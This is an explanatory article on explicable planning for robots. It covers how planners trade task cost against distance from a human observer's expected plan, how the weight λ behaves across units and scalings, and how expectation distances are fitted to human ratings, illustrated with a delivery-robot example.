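# Choosing and adapting the weight on human expectations in explicable planning

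## Explicable planning and the two models it uses

In explicable planning, an AI agent, such as a robot or a software assistant, chooses its behaviour partly by how closely it matches what a human observer expects. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for robots that receive a goal from a person and work out the steps themselves. Such a robot can reach its goal by steps that make no sense to the people around it. The expected behaviour is often not the best one for the task, so an explicable agent usually gives up some task performance, and somebody has to decide how much.

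### The vocabulary of planning

A *state* is a description of everything in the world that matters for a task, such as where the robot is, whether it is carrying a parcel and which doors are open. An *action* changes the state. In the textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) represent a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before the agent can act), a list of facts it makes true and a list of facts it makes false. For instance, to pick up a parcel, a robot must stand next to it with an empty tray; afterwards the parcel is on the tray and no longer on the shelf. Every action also has a cost, which may stand for time, energy or wear.

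A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if it leads from the initial state to a state in which the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan has a lower cost.

All this assumes that each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, researchers mostly use a *Markov decision process*, which gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action, and a reward, a number that measures how good that step is. Costs are negative rewards. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Because the agent can't know in advance which states it will reach, a fixed sequence of actions is of little use, and it needs a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. The *return* of one run is the sum of its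 rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest average return, which textbooks call the "expected return". "Expected" is a statistical term here and doesn't refer to what an observer expects.

### One robot, two models

Suppose a robot carries parcels from the mailroom of an office building to a desk at the far end, watched by the supervisor who gave it the goal. The direct corridor is narrow, so the robot's safety controller makes it move very slowly there. A long detour around the edge of the floor allows full speed. A mixed route follows the corridor part of the way and then switches to the faster passages. By the robot's own costs, the detour is best, the mixed route second, and the direct corridor worst. The supervisor doesn't know about the speed limit and expects the robot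 to take the direct corridor, so when it turns away, she thinks it is going the wrong way.

The planner has made no mistake, but the supervisor's model of the robot differs from the one the robot plans with. The *agent's model* is what the robot plans with: its actions, their effects, and its costs or rewards. The *human's mental model* is what the supervisor believes the agent's model to be, and she bases her expectations on it. In her model the corridor has no speed limit, so the shortest route is also the fastest, and the detour looks like a waste of time.

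Explicable planning needs the human's mental model of the robot, which is the robot as the person sees it. Zhang and colleagues place this one level deeper than a model of what the person wants and is about to do, which a robot needs in order to keep out of people's way. They point out that the mental model is hidden from the robot and can differ from the robot's own model in any respect, even in the terms it uses.

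The two models can differ in more than costs. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, describe a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. The car's sensing and steering make the manoeuvre a good one, but a passenger who assumes the car has a human's driving abilities finds it reckless. A robot's appearance also affects what people believe about it. According to *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people attribute more mental capacities to robots that look more human, and wrong ideas about those capacities make a robot's behaviour harder to predict. The models may also differ on facts about the surroundings, a situation that *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) addresses for robots that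 assist people.

The supervisor's expectation is easy to guess, because people generally expect a moving thing to take a short path. In *Explicability?*, a survey of the field's terms, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) warn that expectations are not so easy to guess in tasks made up of many different actions. People can have very different ideas of how a robot should tidy a kitchen, and a model learned from a crowd may fit a particular person badly.

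### Why the robot needs both

Kulkarni and colleagues use the human's mental model only as "a guide, and not an oracle". With a perfect copy of the supervisor's model, the robot could in principle do exactly what she expects, but they reject this because the expected plan may be impossible for the robot or far too inefficient. If the corridor has a step that the robot's wheels cannot climb, the plan she expects cannot deliver the parcel. With only the speed limit, the plan works, but the parcel is late.

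Ignoring the human's model can also do harm, though researchers have asserted these harms more often than they have measured them. Zhang and colleagues name confusion, extra mental effort and possible risks to safety. Kulkarni and colleagues add lost productivity and lost trust, but they support the claim with a citation rather than their own measurements. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, attribute a history of serious accidents with automated systems to "automation surprises", cases where a machine is about to do one thing and its operator believes it will do another. A supervisor who thinks the robot has broken down may also stop it to look for the fault, which would lose the time the detour was meant to save.

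There is direct evidence, at least for robot motion, that departing from people's expectations can confuse them. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had novice users judge trajectories that deliberately departed from the expected path to show where the robot was heading. The departures helped up to a limit, beyond which the motion became confusing and people's confidence that they knew the robot's intent dropped significantly. This finding concerns confidence about intent, not trust or productivity, but it suggests that the size of a departure matters as well as its presence.

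So the robot has a reason to consider both models, and the mixed route is a possible compromise. Most methods look for a compromise by minimising a weighted sum of the plan's cost and its distance from what the person expects.

### What explicability measures

Chakraborti and colleagues define *explicability* as how closely a plan matches the observer's expectations, given a known goal. The supervisor knows which desk the parcel is for, so she judges how the robot gets there.

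To turn the definition into a number, one first needs the set of plans that the observer would expect. Researchers often take these to be the optimal plans in the human's mental model. One then measures the distance from the robot's plan to the nearest plan in that set:

expectation distance of π = the smallest D(π, π′) over all expected plans π′

Here π is the robot's plan and D measures the difference between two plans. A distance of zero means a full match, and a larger distance means a less explicable plan. D might count the actions that two plans do not share, or compare their costs in the human's mental model. Under either measure, the direct corridor has distance zero, the mixed route a moderate distance and the detour the largest. In other problems the two measures can rank plans differently, so a plan's distance depends on the choice of D as well as on the observer.

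*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) defines explicability through probabilities instead. The observer has one or more candidate models of the robot, plus the hypothesis that she does not understand it at all, under which all behaviours are about equally likely. She updates her beliefs as she watches, and the robot's behaviour is more explicable the more probability stays on the candidate models. If there is only one candidate model and the observer considers plans exponentially less likely as their cost rises, this score depends on the same cost difference as a distance-based measure.

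It also implies that a roundabout route should surprise people more when the robot has passed up many better ones, which a distance between two plans cannot capture. Sreedharan and colleagues asked people to rate a route on two nearly identical maps, one of which allowed more ways to the goal, from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The average was 8.2 on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the other (p = 0.04). The gap is small and comes from the 22 of 34 participants who passed a check on what they expected, so it is tentative support at best. If it holds up, the delivery robot's detour will look stranger in a building with several decent shortcuts than in one where the detour is the only other way.

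Expectations also differ from preferences. The supervisor expects the robot to take the direct corridor, but she might prefer whichever route brings the parcel soonest. Chakraborti and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice and that people who label robot behaviour in experiments may report what they like instead of what they expect. They consider the early studies by Zhang's and Kulkarni's teams noticeably open to this problem. The opening example of Zhang and colleagues shows how easily the two can be confused. A robot told to darken a room could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs may be easiest for a robot that can hardly move. People would neither expect nor want that plan.

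The same founding paper uses "explicability" in a sense that later work has partly abandoned. Zhang and colleagues asked whether an observer could attach a meaningful task to each action, and scored a plan by the share of actions that could be labeled this way. Chakraborti and colleagues object that a person can label every action in a plan without having expected the plan. The delivery robot example supports their objection, because the supervisor can label each turn of the detour "delivering the parcel" and still wonder why the robot is taking that route.

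### Legibility, predictability and explanation

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) call motion *legible* when it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Here the observer works out the goal from the actions, whereas to form expectations she starts from a known goal and predicts the actions that should follow. Suppose the supervisor does not know which of two neighbouring desks the parcel is for. She would expect the robot to take the direct corridor to either desk, so that route is explicable, but she cannot infer the goal from it. Swerving early towards one side would reveal the goal but look odd. Experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, support the claim that revealing the goal and matching expectations can conflict. They call matching expectations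 "predictability", which in the literature on robot motion means roughly what planning researchers call explicability.

The conflict has a limit, because a path can be too odd to reveal the robot's goal. In another online study, Sreedharan and colleagues told viewers that an office robot might be fetching coffee or mail, or might have some other task, and placed a plant and a trash bin on the map. One group saw the robot veer so far to one side that it could no longer reach the mail. Under the older definition of legibility this is strong evidence for coffee, yet 27 of 30 viewers concluded that the robot wanted neither. Of 31 people who saw an ordinary route to the coffee, 28 named the goal correctly. The difference is large, though it comes from one pair of maps. Exaggerating a path seems to reveal the goal only to observers who are sure they know all the possible goals.

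In planning research, *predictability* is how well an observer can foresee the rest of a plan. Fisac and colleagues measure it as the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first few actions correctly infers all the remaining ones. Once the delivery robot is well into the detour, with no side passages left, the supervisor can foresee every remaining turn, so the route is now predictable even though it is not the one she expected. Conversely, if the direct corridor split around a courtyard into two equally short branches, she would accept either branch without surprise but could not tell beforehand which one the robot would take.

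A surprising action can even be worthwhile when a person has to coordinate with the robot. Fisac and colleagues had robots visit a set of targets. In one layout, the first stop of the shortest tour left the order of the last three targets unclear, while a less efficient first stop made the whole remaining order obvious. In their online experiment, with 200 participants after exclusions, people predicted the remaining order significantly better when the robot planned to make it predictable. In a follow-up with physical robots, participants worked more effectively with such a robot than with one that took the shortest tour, and they preferred it. A planner that penalises every departure from the expected plan will miss cases where a departure helps people coordinate with the robot.

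*Explanation* changes the human's mental model instead of the robot's behaviour. The robot takes the detour and sends the supervisor a message that it can only move very slowly in the corridor. If she believes the message, the detour becomes the plan she would expect, and the expectation distance falls to zero without any change of route. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats explanation and expected behaviour as complements, since both aim to reduce the difference between the robot's model and the user's idea of it. A robot can also use a mismatch with expectations to decide when to explain itself. The robot in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) does so when, according to its records, its next action does not usually follow the current one.

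Explicable behaviour can entrench a false belief that an explanation would tend to correct. Each time the robot crawls down the direct corridor to match the supervisor's expectations, she has more reason to think this is its best route. Sreedharan and colleagues compare such behaviour to a white lie, told without malice to smooth the interaction. They suggest a stricter version, in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the person expects. The delivery robot would then take the detour, because that is the only optimal route in its model.

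## The weighted sum of task cost and human expectation

A planner can compare a cheap but surprising plan with an expensive but expected one if it turns both properties into a single number. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explicability for Robot Task Planning*, a workshop paper from 2016, proposed that the robot should look for the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + λ × expectation distance of π

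The robot's model determines the cost, and the human's mental model determines the distance. The *trade-off weight* λ, which Zhang and colleagues write as α and call the "relative weight", is the most task cost the robot will accept to reduce the distance by one unit. The robot therefore prefers a more expected plan whenever its extra cost is smaller than λ times the reduction in distance. With λ = 0, the robot minimizes task cost alone. With a very large λ, it takes the most expected plan it can carry out and uses cost only to choose between equally expected plans.

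Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and had a high lifting cost but looked like all the others, so the lowest-cost plan sometimes contained moves that seemed pointless. Thirteen people watched recordings of the robot solving eight problems, once with the lowest-cost plan and once with an explicable plan, and rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10. The explicable plans averaged 9.65 and the lowest-cost plans 6.92 (p < 0.001). The team had picked problems where the lowest-cost plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary problems. The paper reports neither the value of the weight λ nor the added cost of the explicable plans, so the experiment supports considering expectations but does not show which λ to use. The planner also used explicability to guide a greedy search,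 which may stop at a plan that does not minimise the weighted sum.

### Other ways to write the same trade-off

Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, put the weight on the cost and minimise

expectation distance + γ × cost

Dividing the weighted sum by a positive γ does not change which plan has the lowest total, and it gives cost + (1/γ) × expectation distance, so λ = 1/γ. Expectations therefore have more influence when γ is small, which is when λ is large. This γ is unrelated to the discount factor of a Markov decision process.

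Some planners use weights that add up to 1, as Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026) do in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* for robots that balance several aims. If the distance has weight w and the cost has weight 1 − w, then λ = w/(1 − w). A weight of w = 0.5 gives λ = 1, w = 0.9 gives λ = 9 and w = 0.99 gives λ = 99. When w is close to 1, a small change in w greatly changes how much task cost the robot will accept to reduce the distance.

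In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues define the best plan without any visible weight. They minimise

cost(π) + f(expectation distance of π)

where f can be any increasing function. Choosing f(D) = λD brings back the weighted sum, with the weight inside f. But f may also curve upwards, so that the eighth unit of departure counts for much more than the first. In that case no single λ describes the trade-off, because the price of one unit depends on how far the plan has already departed from what the person expects. The textbook gives simplicity as the reason for adding the two terms.

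### The delivery robot in numbers

Suppose the delivery robot takes 10 minutes by the detour, 15 by the mixed route and 18 by the direct corridor. Let the expectation distance be the number of actions in which the robot's plan differs from the plan the supervisor expects. The distance is 8 for the detour and 5 for the mixed route. The supervisor expects the direct route, but not the one stop the robot must make there to recalibrate its sensors, so that route has a distance of 1.

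| Route | Cost (minutes) | Distance | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 1.5 | Sum at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 10 | 8 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Mixed | 15 | 5 | 17.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Direct | 18 | 1 | 18.5 | 19 | 19.5 | 20 |

The detour has the lowest sum at λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and the direct corridor has the lowest at λ = 1.5 and λ = 2. The choice changes at the *switching point*, the weight at which the two sums are equal. Solving 10 + 8λ = 18 + λ gives λ = 8/7, or about 1.14. This is the 8 extra minutes the direct corridor takes divided by the 7 units of distance it removes.

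Changing λ affects the robot's behaviour only when it crosses a switching point, so the shift from efficient to familiar behaviour in this example is abrupt. The robot takes the detour at every λ from 0.2 to 1.1, but raising λ to 1.2 sends it down the direct corridor, which is 8 minutes slower.

### A compromise that no weight selects

The mixed route does not have the lowest sum at any weight. It takes 5 more minutes than the detour and reduces the distance by 3 units, so the detour has a lower sum than the mixed route whenever λ is below 5/3. The direct corridor takes 3 more minutes than the mixed route and reduces the distance by another 4 units, so it has a lower sum whenever λ is above 3/4. The robot would choose the mixed route only if λ were both above 5/3 and below 3/4, which is impossible.

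Yet the mixed route is a *Pareto-optimal plan*, meaning that no other plan does better on one aim without doing worse on the other. The detour is faster but less expected, and the direct corridor is more expected but slower. A supervisor could reasonably want the mixed route as a compromise.

A Pareto-optimal plan is *supported* if it minimises the weighted sum for at least one choice of positive weights. *MultiObjectiveAlgorithms.jl* (2025), which describes a software package, uses the same definition. The detour and the direct corridor are supported, but the mixed route is not. If each route is plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and distance on the vertical one, the straight line from the detour to the direct corridor passes through a distance of about 3.6 at a cost of 15 minutes. The mixed route has the same cost but a distance of 5, so it lies above the line. Minimising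 a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight edge towards the points from the lower left until it touches one. Changing λ only tilts the edge, and at any tilt it touches the detour or the direct corridor before it reaches the mixed route. Kalavadia and colleagues state the general result for robot paths, which is that a weighted sum, over all weights, finds exactly the Pareto-optimal paths on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points.

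The robot will choose some compromises if λ is set suitably. If the mixed route had a distance of 3 instead of 5, the robot would choose it for any λ between 1 and 1.5. Hanni and Zhang describe a taxi with three possible schedules, whose payoffs are 5.2, 4.2 and −2.4 and whose explicability scores are 0.123, 0.143 and 0.161. Treating payoff as negative cost makes the middle schedule best for every λ between 50 and about 367.

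Simulations suggest that the weighted sum can miss many trade-offs. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, planned robot paths to be short and keep away from obstacles. They drew 200 random sets of weights and counted the clearly different paths that resulted. With two obstacles, the weighted sum produced 9 paths and an alternative formula produced 17. On a larger map with 1,000 points, the counts were 11 and 40. These results show that a finer search over weights would not fill the gaps. They don't measure how often explicable planning loses a plan that somebody would want, because short paths and wide clearance are different aims from low cost and human expectations.

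The alternative formula is the *weighted maximum*, which scores each plan only by the larger of its weighted cost and weighted distance. For the delivery robot, it could minimise the larger of the cost and twice the distance. The detour then scores 16, the mixed route 15 and the direct corridor 18, so the robot takes the mixed route. With suitable weights, the weighted maximum can select any Pareto-optimal plan. But its weight no longer sets a fixed trade-off between minutes and distance. As long as twice the distance is the larger number, saving a minute changes the score only through a small term that Wilde and colleagues add to break ties.

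The textbook's function f can also make the mixed route win. The penalty must rise by less than 3 minutes between distances of 1 and 5, and by more than 5 minutes between distances of 5 and 8. A penalty of 0.02 times the cube of the distance meets both conditions, with sums of about 18.0 for the detour, 17.5 for the mixed route and 20.2 for the direct corridor. Such a curve would suit a supervisor who ignores small oddities but thinks the robot has broken down when it strays far from the expected route. Designers can also keep the sum unchanged and limit how much performance the robot may lose.

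The missing compromise hardly matters if only averages over many deliveries count. The robot can then take the direct corridor on five trips out of eight and the detour on the other three. This averages 15 minutes, the same as the mixed route, but the average distance is about 3.6 instead of 5. However, the supervisor may find a robot that keeps changing its route stranger than one that always takes the same slightly odd route, and an average of single-trip distances doesn't measure that.

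### Why planners use the sum anyway

A weighted sum is easy to state and needs only one extra number. It can also be easy to solve. Suppose the expectation distance is the difference in cost, in the human's mental model, between the robot's plan and the best plan. Each action a then has a cost c(a) in the agent's model and a cost c′(a) in the human's. The cost of the best plan in the human's model is the same whichever plan the robot picks, so it drops out of the comparison, and minimising the weighted sum means minimising the total of

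c(a) + λ × c′(a)

over the actions in the plan. As long as the plan is valid in both models, this is ordinary planning with altered action costs. Sreedharan and colleagues likewise note that with this distance one can translate explicable planning into a classical planning problem.

Other distance measures cause more trouble because, as the textbook points out, the distance of an unfinished plan can go down as well as up when the robot adds an action. A search that always extends the most expected partial plan may therefore reach the goal with a plan that is not the most expected one. The textbook's own search has to continue after its first solution and check the remaining plans within a cost limit. The argument that the weighted sum works with ordinary planners is therefore good for some distance measures and weak for others.

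The weighted maximum is harder to minimize than the weighted sum, even in simple cases. When both aims are sums over the segments of a path on a map, a planner can find the path with the lowest weighted sum in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the map's size. Wilde and colleagues proved that finding the path with the lowest weighted maximum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every map. The practical difference has shrunk, since Kalavadia and colleagues report an approximate method that runs 10 to 100 times faster than earlier planners for the weighted maximum, with solutions of similar quality.

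They also prove that, with two aims and the same weights in both formulas, the plan that minimizes the weighted sum scores at most twice as badly on the weighted maximum as the best plan does. With a weight of 2 on distance, the delivery robot's plan with the lowest weighted sum is the direct corridor, which scores 18 on the weighted maximum against 15 for the mixed route. That is 20 per cent worse, well inside the limit. The difference matters only if somebody had a reason to want the mixed route.

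### Why a weight does not carry over

In the delivery example, λ is measured in minutes per unexpected action. If the cost were in seconds, the switching point would be 480/7, or about 69, for the same routes and supervisor. The unit of distance also matters. If a programmer split every action into ten small movements and counted those, the distances would become 80, 50 and 10, and the switching point would fall to 8/70, or about 0.11. A designer who kept the old setting of λ = 1 would unintentionally change the robot's route from the detour to the direct corridor.

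For the same reason, the values of λ from two experiments are not directly comparable. The taxi's weights run from 50 to 367 only because its explicability scores differ by hundredths. If the scores were in per cent, the weights would run from 0.5 to 3.67.

When the distance is scaled from 0 to 1, the penalty for a puzzling action can depend on the length of the plan. If the distance is the share of actions that people cannot connect with the task, the reverse of the score that Zhang and colleagues used, one puzzling action adds 0.1 to the distance of a ten-action plan and 0.02 to that of a fifty-action plan. At a fixed λ, the robot will therefore accept up to five times as much extra task cost to avoid the puzzling action in the shorter plan. The designer may want this, but it results from how the distance is measured, not from a decision about how much puzzling actions matter.

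Mistakes of this kind are common enough to have their own entry in *OptArgus* (2026), a catalogue and checker for errors in optimisation models written by language models. In its example, cost is measured in money and emissions in tons, and with a weight of 1 on each, one can dominate the other. The entry also warns against confusing a weight that expresses importance with a coefficient that converts units. λ serves as both, so a large value might reflect a strong concern for human expectations or just the unit chosen for cost. Scaling each quantity to between 0 and 1 does not reliably fix this. *The Weights can be Harmful* (2022), on search methods in software engineering, criticises a common scaling formula, v/(1 + v), because the quantity with the larger values can still dominate.

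If a change of units multiplies every distance by ten, dividing the weight λ by ten offsets it. The designer has to set λ again when switching to a different kind of distance, because the two kinds can rank plans differently, so no fixed factor converts one into the other.

### Three things the weight can stand for

The formula leaves the meaning of λ open. It may be a setting that a designer adjusts until the robot behaves well, an estimate of the harm that surprising someone will cause later, or a measure of how much performance a particular person would give up for familiar behavior. Each interpretation requires different evidence, and a value that is right under one can be wrong under another.

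**A designer's setting.** Kalavadia and colleagues treat weights as tuning parameters that an outside decision maker chooses. Such a λ is good if the robot's choices are acceptable across the tasks it will meet, so the evidence for it is people's judgements about behaviour. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a check that applies here. When people agree that one course of behaviour is better than another, the formula should rank them the same way. Each such agreement narrows the range of λ. If the staff agree that the direct corridor is better than the detour, λ must be above 8/7. If they also agree, on another errand, that removing 4 units of distance does not justify 6 extra minutes, λ must be below 1.5. If they agree that the mixed route is the best of the three, no λ produces that ranking, and the designer needs a different formula.

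Knox and colleagues also warn that adjusting a reward by trial and error has unexamined consequences. A weight that makes one algorithm behave well in one building may be making up for a flaw in the distance measure, and it may fail in another. Judgements on tasks that the designer did not use for tuning would be stronger evidence.

When λ represents the time lost later because the robot surprised someone, it estimates a measurable quantity. If each extra unit of distance raises the chance that the supervisor stops the robot by 5 percentage points, and a stop takes up 20 minutes, then one unit of distance adds an average of 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute. In that case λ = 1, and the robot should take the detour. If a stop takes up 30 minutes, λ = 1.5 and the direct corridor is better. To estimate λ, a designer could assign routes at random, record how often people intervene and how much time they lose,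 and check that the loss grows in proportion to distance. If the loss rises sharply beyond some distance, a constant λ is the wrong model. If the 10 minutes for the detour already include an allowance for stops, λ must exclude those stops so that the same loss isn't counted twice.

Surprise may also wear off. Sreedharan and colleagues model this in their textbook by multiplying the penalty for surprise by a factor below 1 at each repetition, while counting the task cost in full every time. In a demonstration they set the factor to 0.9, a value they chose rather than measured. For a delivery robot making a single trip with λ = 1.5, the direct corridor has the lower weighted sum, 19.5 against 22 for the detour. If the robot must take the same route on ten trips and λ starts at 1.5, the average weight falls to about 0.98. This is below the switching point, so the detour becomes the better route.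 If people get used to odd behaviour, a weight from a one-off experiment will be too high for a robot they see every day.

The weight λ can represent a person's own preference. Wilde and colleagues note that researchers in human-robot interaction commonly model what users want as a weighted sum and learn the weights from their feedback. λ is then a *value trade-off*, which Keeney (2002) defines in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. The evidence for λ is the point at which the supervisor no longer minds which route the robot takes. If she would accept at most 8 extra minutes for the direct corridor over the detour, her λ is 8/7.

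Asking her how important familiarity is compared with speed is a poor substitute. Suppose she calls them equally important, and the planner rescales both so that the best route scores 0 and the worst scores 1. In her building, equal weights mean that 8 minutes are worth 7 units of distance. In a building where the detour saves only 2 minutes, the same answer means that 2 minutes are worth 7 units. To keep her actual trade-off, she would have to give speed a quarter of its former importance relative to familiarity. People don't seem to make such corrections. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments in which the importance weights that people stated directly did not change with the range of outcomes, although in theory they should. If she is asked about specific routes, with the minutes given, she can at least see what she would be giving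 up.

Her answer would still reflect only her own preferences. The person waiting at the desk bears the delay but never sees the robot in the corridor, and may not want to wait even a minute longer so that it can take a familiar route. Knox and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars, whose behaviour affects passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators. They found no research on how to measure how well a formula serves such a group.

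## Learning how far a plan departs from what people expect

The planner needs a way to compute the expectation distance before λ can multiply it. The delivery example counted differing actions, which treats every difference alike. The supervisor probably minds some differences more than others. A short stop to recalibrate, for example, may bother her less than a turn away from the destination. Several methods therefore collect people's judgements of plans and fit a distance to them.

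A fitted distance has weights of its own, which are separate from λ. If it combines three measurements of how two plans differ, d₁, d₂ and d₃, the planner minimises

cost(π) + λ × (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)

The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ describe how much each kind of difference adds to a plan's oddness, and ratings of oddness can determine them. These ratings can't determine λ, which sets how many minutes the robot gives up to remove one unit of oddness, because they don't measure time. For example, if a person rates the oddness of one plan 9 out of 10 and another 5, her ratings don't show how much longer she would wait for the less odd plan. More ratings of the same kind would improve the estimates of b₁, b₂ and b₃ but still would not determine λ.

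### Labelling the actions

The robot cannot inspect the human's mental model, so Zhang and colleagues directly learn which actions people can connect with a task. People label the actions one at a time, and an action without a label counts as inexplicable. One minus the share of a plan's actions that are labelled can serve as the plan's distance from what people expect.

In their example, a rover must fill a storage area and observe two places. It drives to a resource and loads it, and the observer labels both actions "collect". She then expects the rover to head for the nearby storage area. Instead, it drives towards an observation point, which she can label "observe". It then drives straight back, and she leaves that action unlabelled. Only the drive back lowers the score, although the drive to the observation point also surprised her. The example therefore supports the objection from Chakraborti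 and colleagues that people can label an action they did not expect.

The team trained a *conditional random field* to score plans that nobody has watched. This is a statistical model that gives a probability for every possible sequence of labels, given a sequence of observations. In the chain form they used, the probability depends on how well each label fits the features of its action and how well neighbouring labels go together. The features can include the type of action, the facts that hold after it, the robot's motion and its distance from a person. Training adjusts how much each feature and each pairing of neighbouring labels counts, so that the labels people gave are as probable as possible.

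In the first tests, a program labelled the actions of a simulated rover by a fixed rule, with no people involved. Roughly, an action was inexplicable if it did not shorten the remaining path to the goal. The rover also had hidden places to visit, which made its plans look odd. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 examples, and its predicted scores for new examples were generally between 50 and 150 per cent of the true scores. They consider this effective, and it may be for ranking plans. When the model picked the most explicable of 20 candidate plans, its choices scored significantly higher than random ones once the plans could include more than one hidden place.

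Errors of that size are serious in a weighted sum. A plan with a true score of 0.8 has a distance of 0.2. If the predicted score can be anywhere from half the true score to the maximum of 1, the predicted distance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. With λ at 20 minutes per unit, the planner would add a penalty of between 0 and 12 minutes to this plan instead of 4.

The team also built the learned scores into a planner and put the added cost at about 10 per cent, though their averages for six trials show increases of 0.4 to 11.6 per cent, or 6.5 per cent overall. This planner used a related score, for how well an observer can foresee the next task, which also raised explicability. It combined the score with the estimated task cost through a function that the paper does not specify, so the increase applies to one unknown setting and could be larger or smaller under another.

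The method's test with people used a block-building robot. The only label was "building tower", so each action either belonged to the tower or did not. The training data came from 23 problems, which the team expanded to about 15,000 examples by swapping the names of the blocks. The lowest-cost plan differed from the most explicable one in only four of the 23 problems, so the model had few distinct cases to learn the difference from. Even so, the 13 participants labelled 97.3 per cent of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8 per cent in the lowest-cost plans.

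The share of labelled actions also agreed fairly well with the participants' overall ratings. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that equals 1 when scores agree perfectly, was 0.78 for the explicable plans and 0.67 for the lowest-cost plans. Agreement was weaker for the odder plans, where an accurate distance matters most.

### Measuring the distance between two plans

A robot with a usable copy of the human's mental model can compute the expected plans and compare its own plan with them. Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, do this with three distances from earlier planning research. The *action distance* compares the sets of distinct actions in the two plans, A(π) and A(π′):

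δ_A = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(π′)| / |A(π) ∪ A(π′)|

The vertical bars count the members of a set, so the fraction is the number of shared actions divided by the number of distinct actions across both plans. The *causal-link distance* δ_C applies the same formula to causal links instead of actions. A causal link joins two successive actions when the earlier one makes true a fact that the later one needs. For instance, picking up a parcel puts it on the tray, and the parcel must be on the tray before it can be handed over.

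The *state-sequence distance* compares the states that the two plans pass through, step by step:

δ_S = (1/n) × [d(s₁, s′₁) + … + d(sₙ′, s′ₙ′) + (n − n′)]

Here n is the length of the longer plan, n′ the length of the shorter, and d(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′| is the share of facts on which two states differ. Each extra step in the longer plan counts as a complete difference. All three distances run from 0 to 1.

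In one of the team's examples, a robot crosses a small grid in which some cells have glass floors. Crossing glass requires special sensors at extra cost, so the robot goes around. An observer expects it to take the shorter route across the glass. The robot's plan has six moves, the expected plan has four, and three moves appear in both. The two plans contain seven distinct moves in total, so δ_A = 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, or about 0.57.

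The action distance ignores order, which can matter a great deal. Suppose a car changes lanes in three small sideways moves and only then turns on its indicator, while its passenger expects it to signal first. Both plans contain the same actions, so δ_A = 0. To compute δ_S, let each state consist of two facts, the car's sideways position from 0 to 3 and the setting of the indicator:

| Step | Expected state | Actual state | Difference |
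|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, on | 1, off | 1 |
| 2 | 1, on | 2, off | 1 |
| 3 | 2, on | 3, off | 1 |
| 4 | 3, on | 3, on | 0 |

The state-sequence distance is 3/4, so it picks up an oddity that the action distance misses completely.

### Fitting the distance to ratings

Human ratings settle how much each distance counts. Raters mark every action in a plan as explicable (1) or inexplicable (0), and the average is the plan's score. For each rated plan, Kulkarni and colleagues find the closest expected plan by adding the three distances with equal weight, and then record the three distances separately. A linear regression looks for the coefficients that make

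score ≈ b₀ − b_A δ_A − b_C δ_C − b_S δ_S

as accurate as possible, usually by minimising the squared errors. Suppose two groups of plans have the same action and causal-link distances, but one has a state-sequence distance of 0.75 and the other 0.25. If raters score the first group 0.3 lower on average, the regression will put b_S near 0.6.

A straight-line formula turned out to fit the ratings poorly. Kulkarni and colleagues tried four kinds of regression in two settings, a simulated self-driving car and a robot that delivers drinks and parcels. They report the fit as R², the share of the variation in scores that the fitted function accounts for:

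| Regression | R², car | R², delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge (linear, with a penalty on large coefficients) | 54% | 31% |
| AdaBoost (a weighted combination of simple models) | 61% | 67% |
| Single decision tree | 75% | 40% |
| Random forest (the average of many decision trees) | 90% | 75% |

They chose the random forest, which has no fixed coefficients. Its trees sort plans by thresholds on the distances, so changing one distance can matter a lot for some plans and not at all for others.

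These figures come from few ratings. For the car, 20 licensed drivers gave 159 ratings of 40 plans, and the delivery robot had 40 ratings, two per plan. The team does not report the fit on ratings held back from training, and a random forest can fit its training data much better than new data, so 90 and 75 per cent may well be too high. Several people rated each plan, but its three distances are the same for all of them, so the fitted function predicts a typical rater's score and cannot represent that some people are more easily surprised than others.

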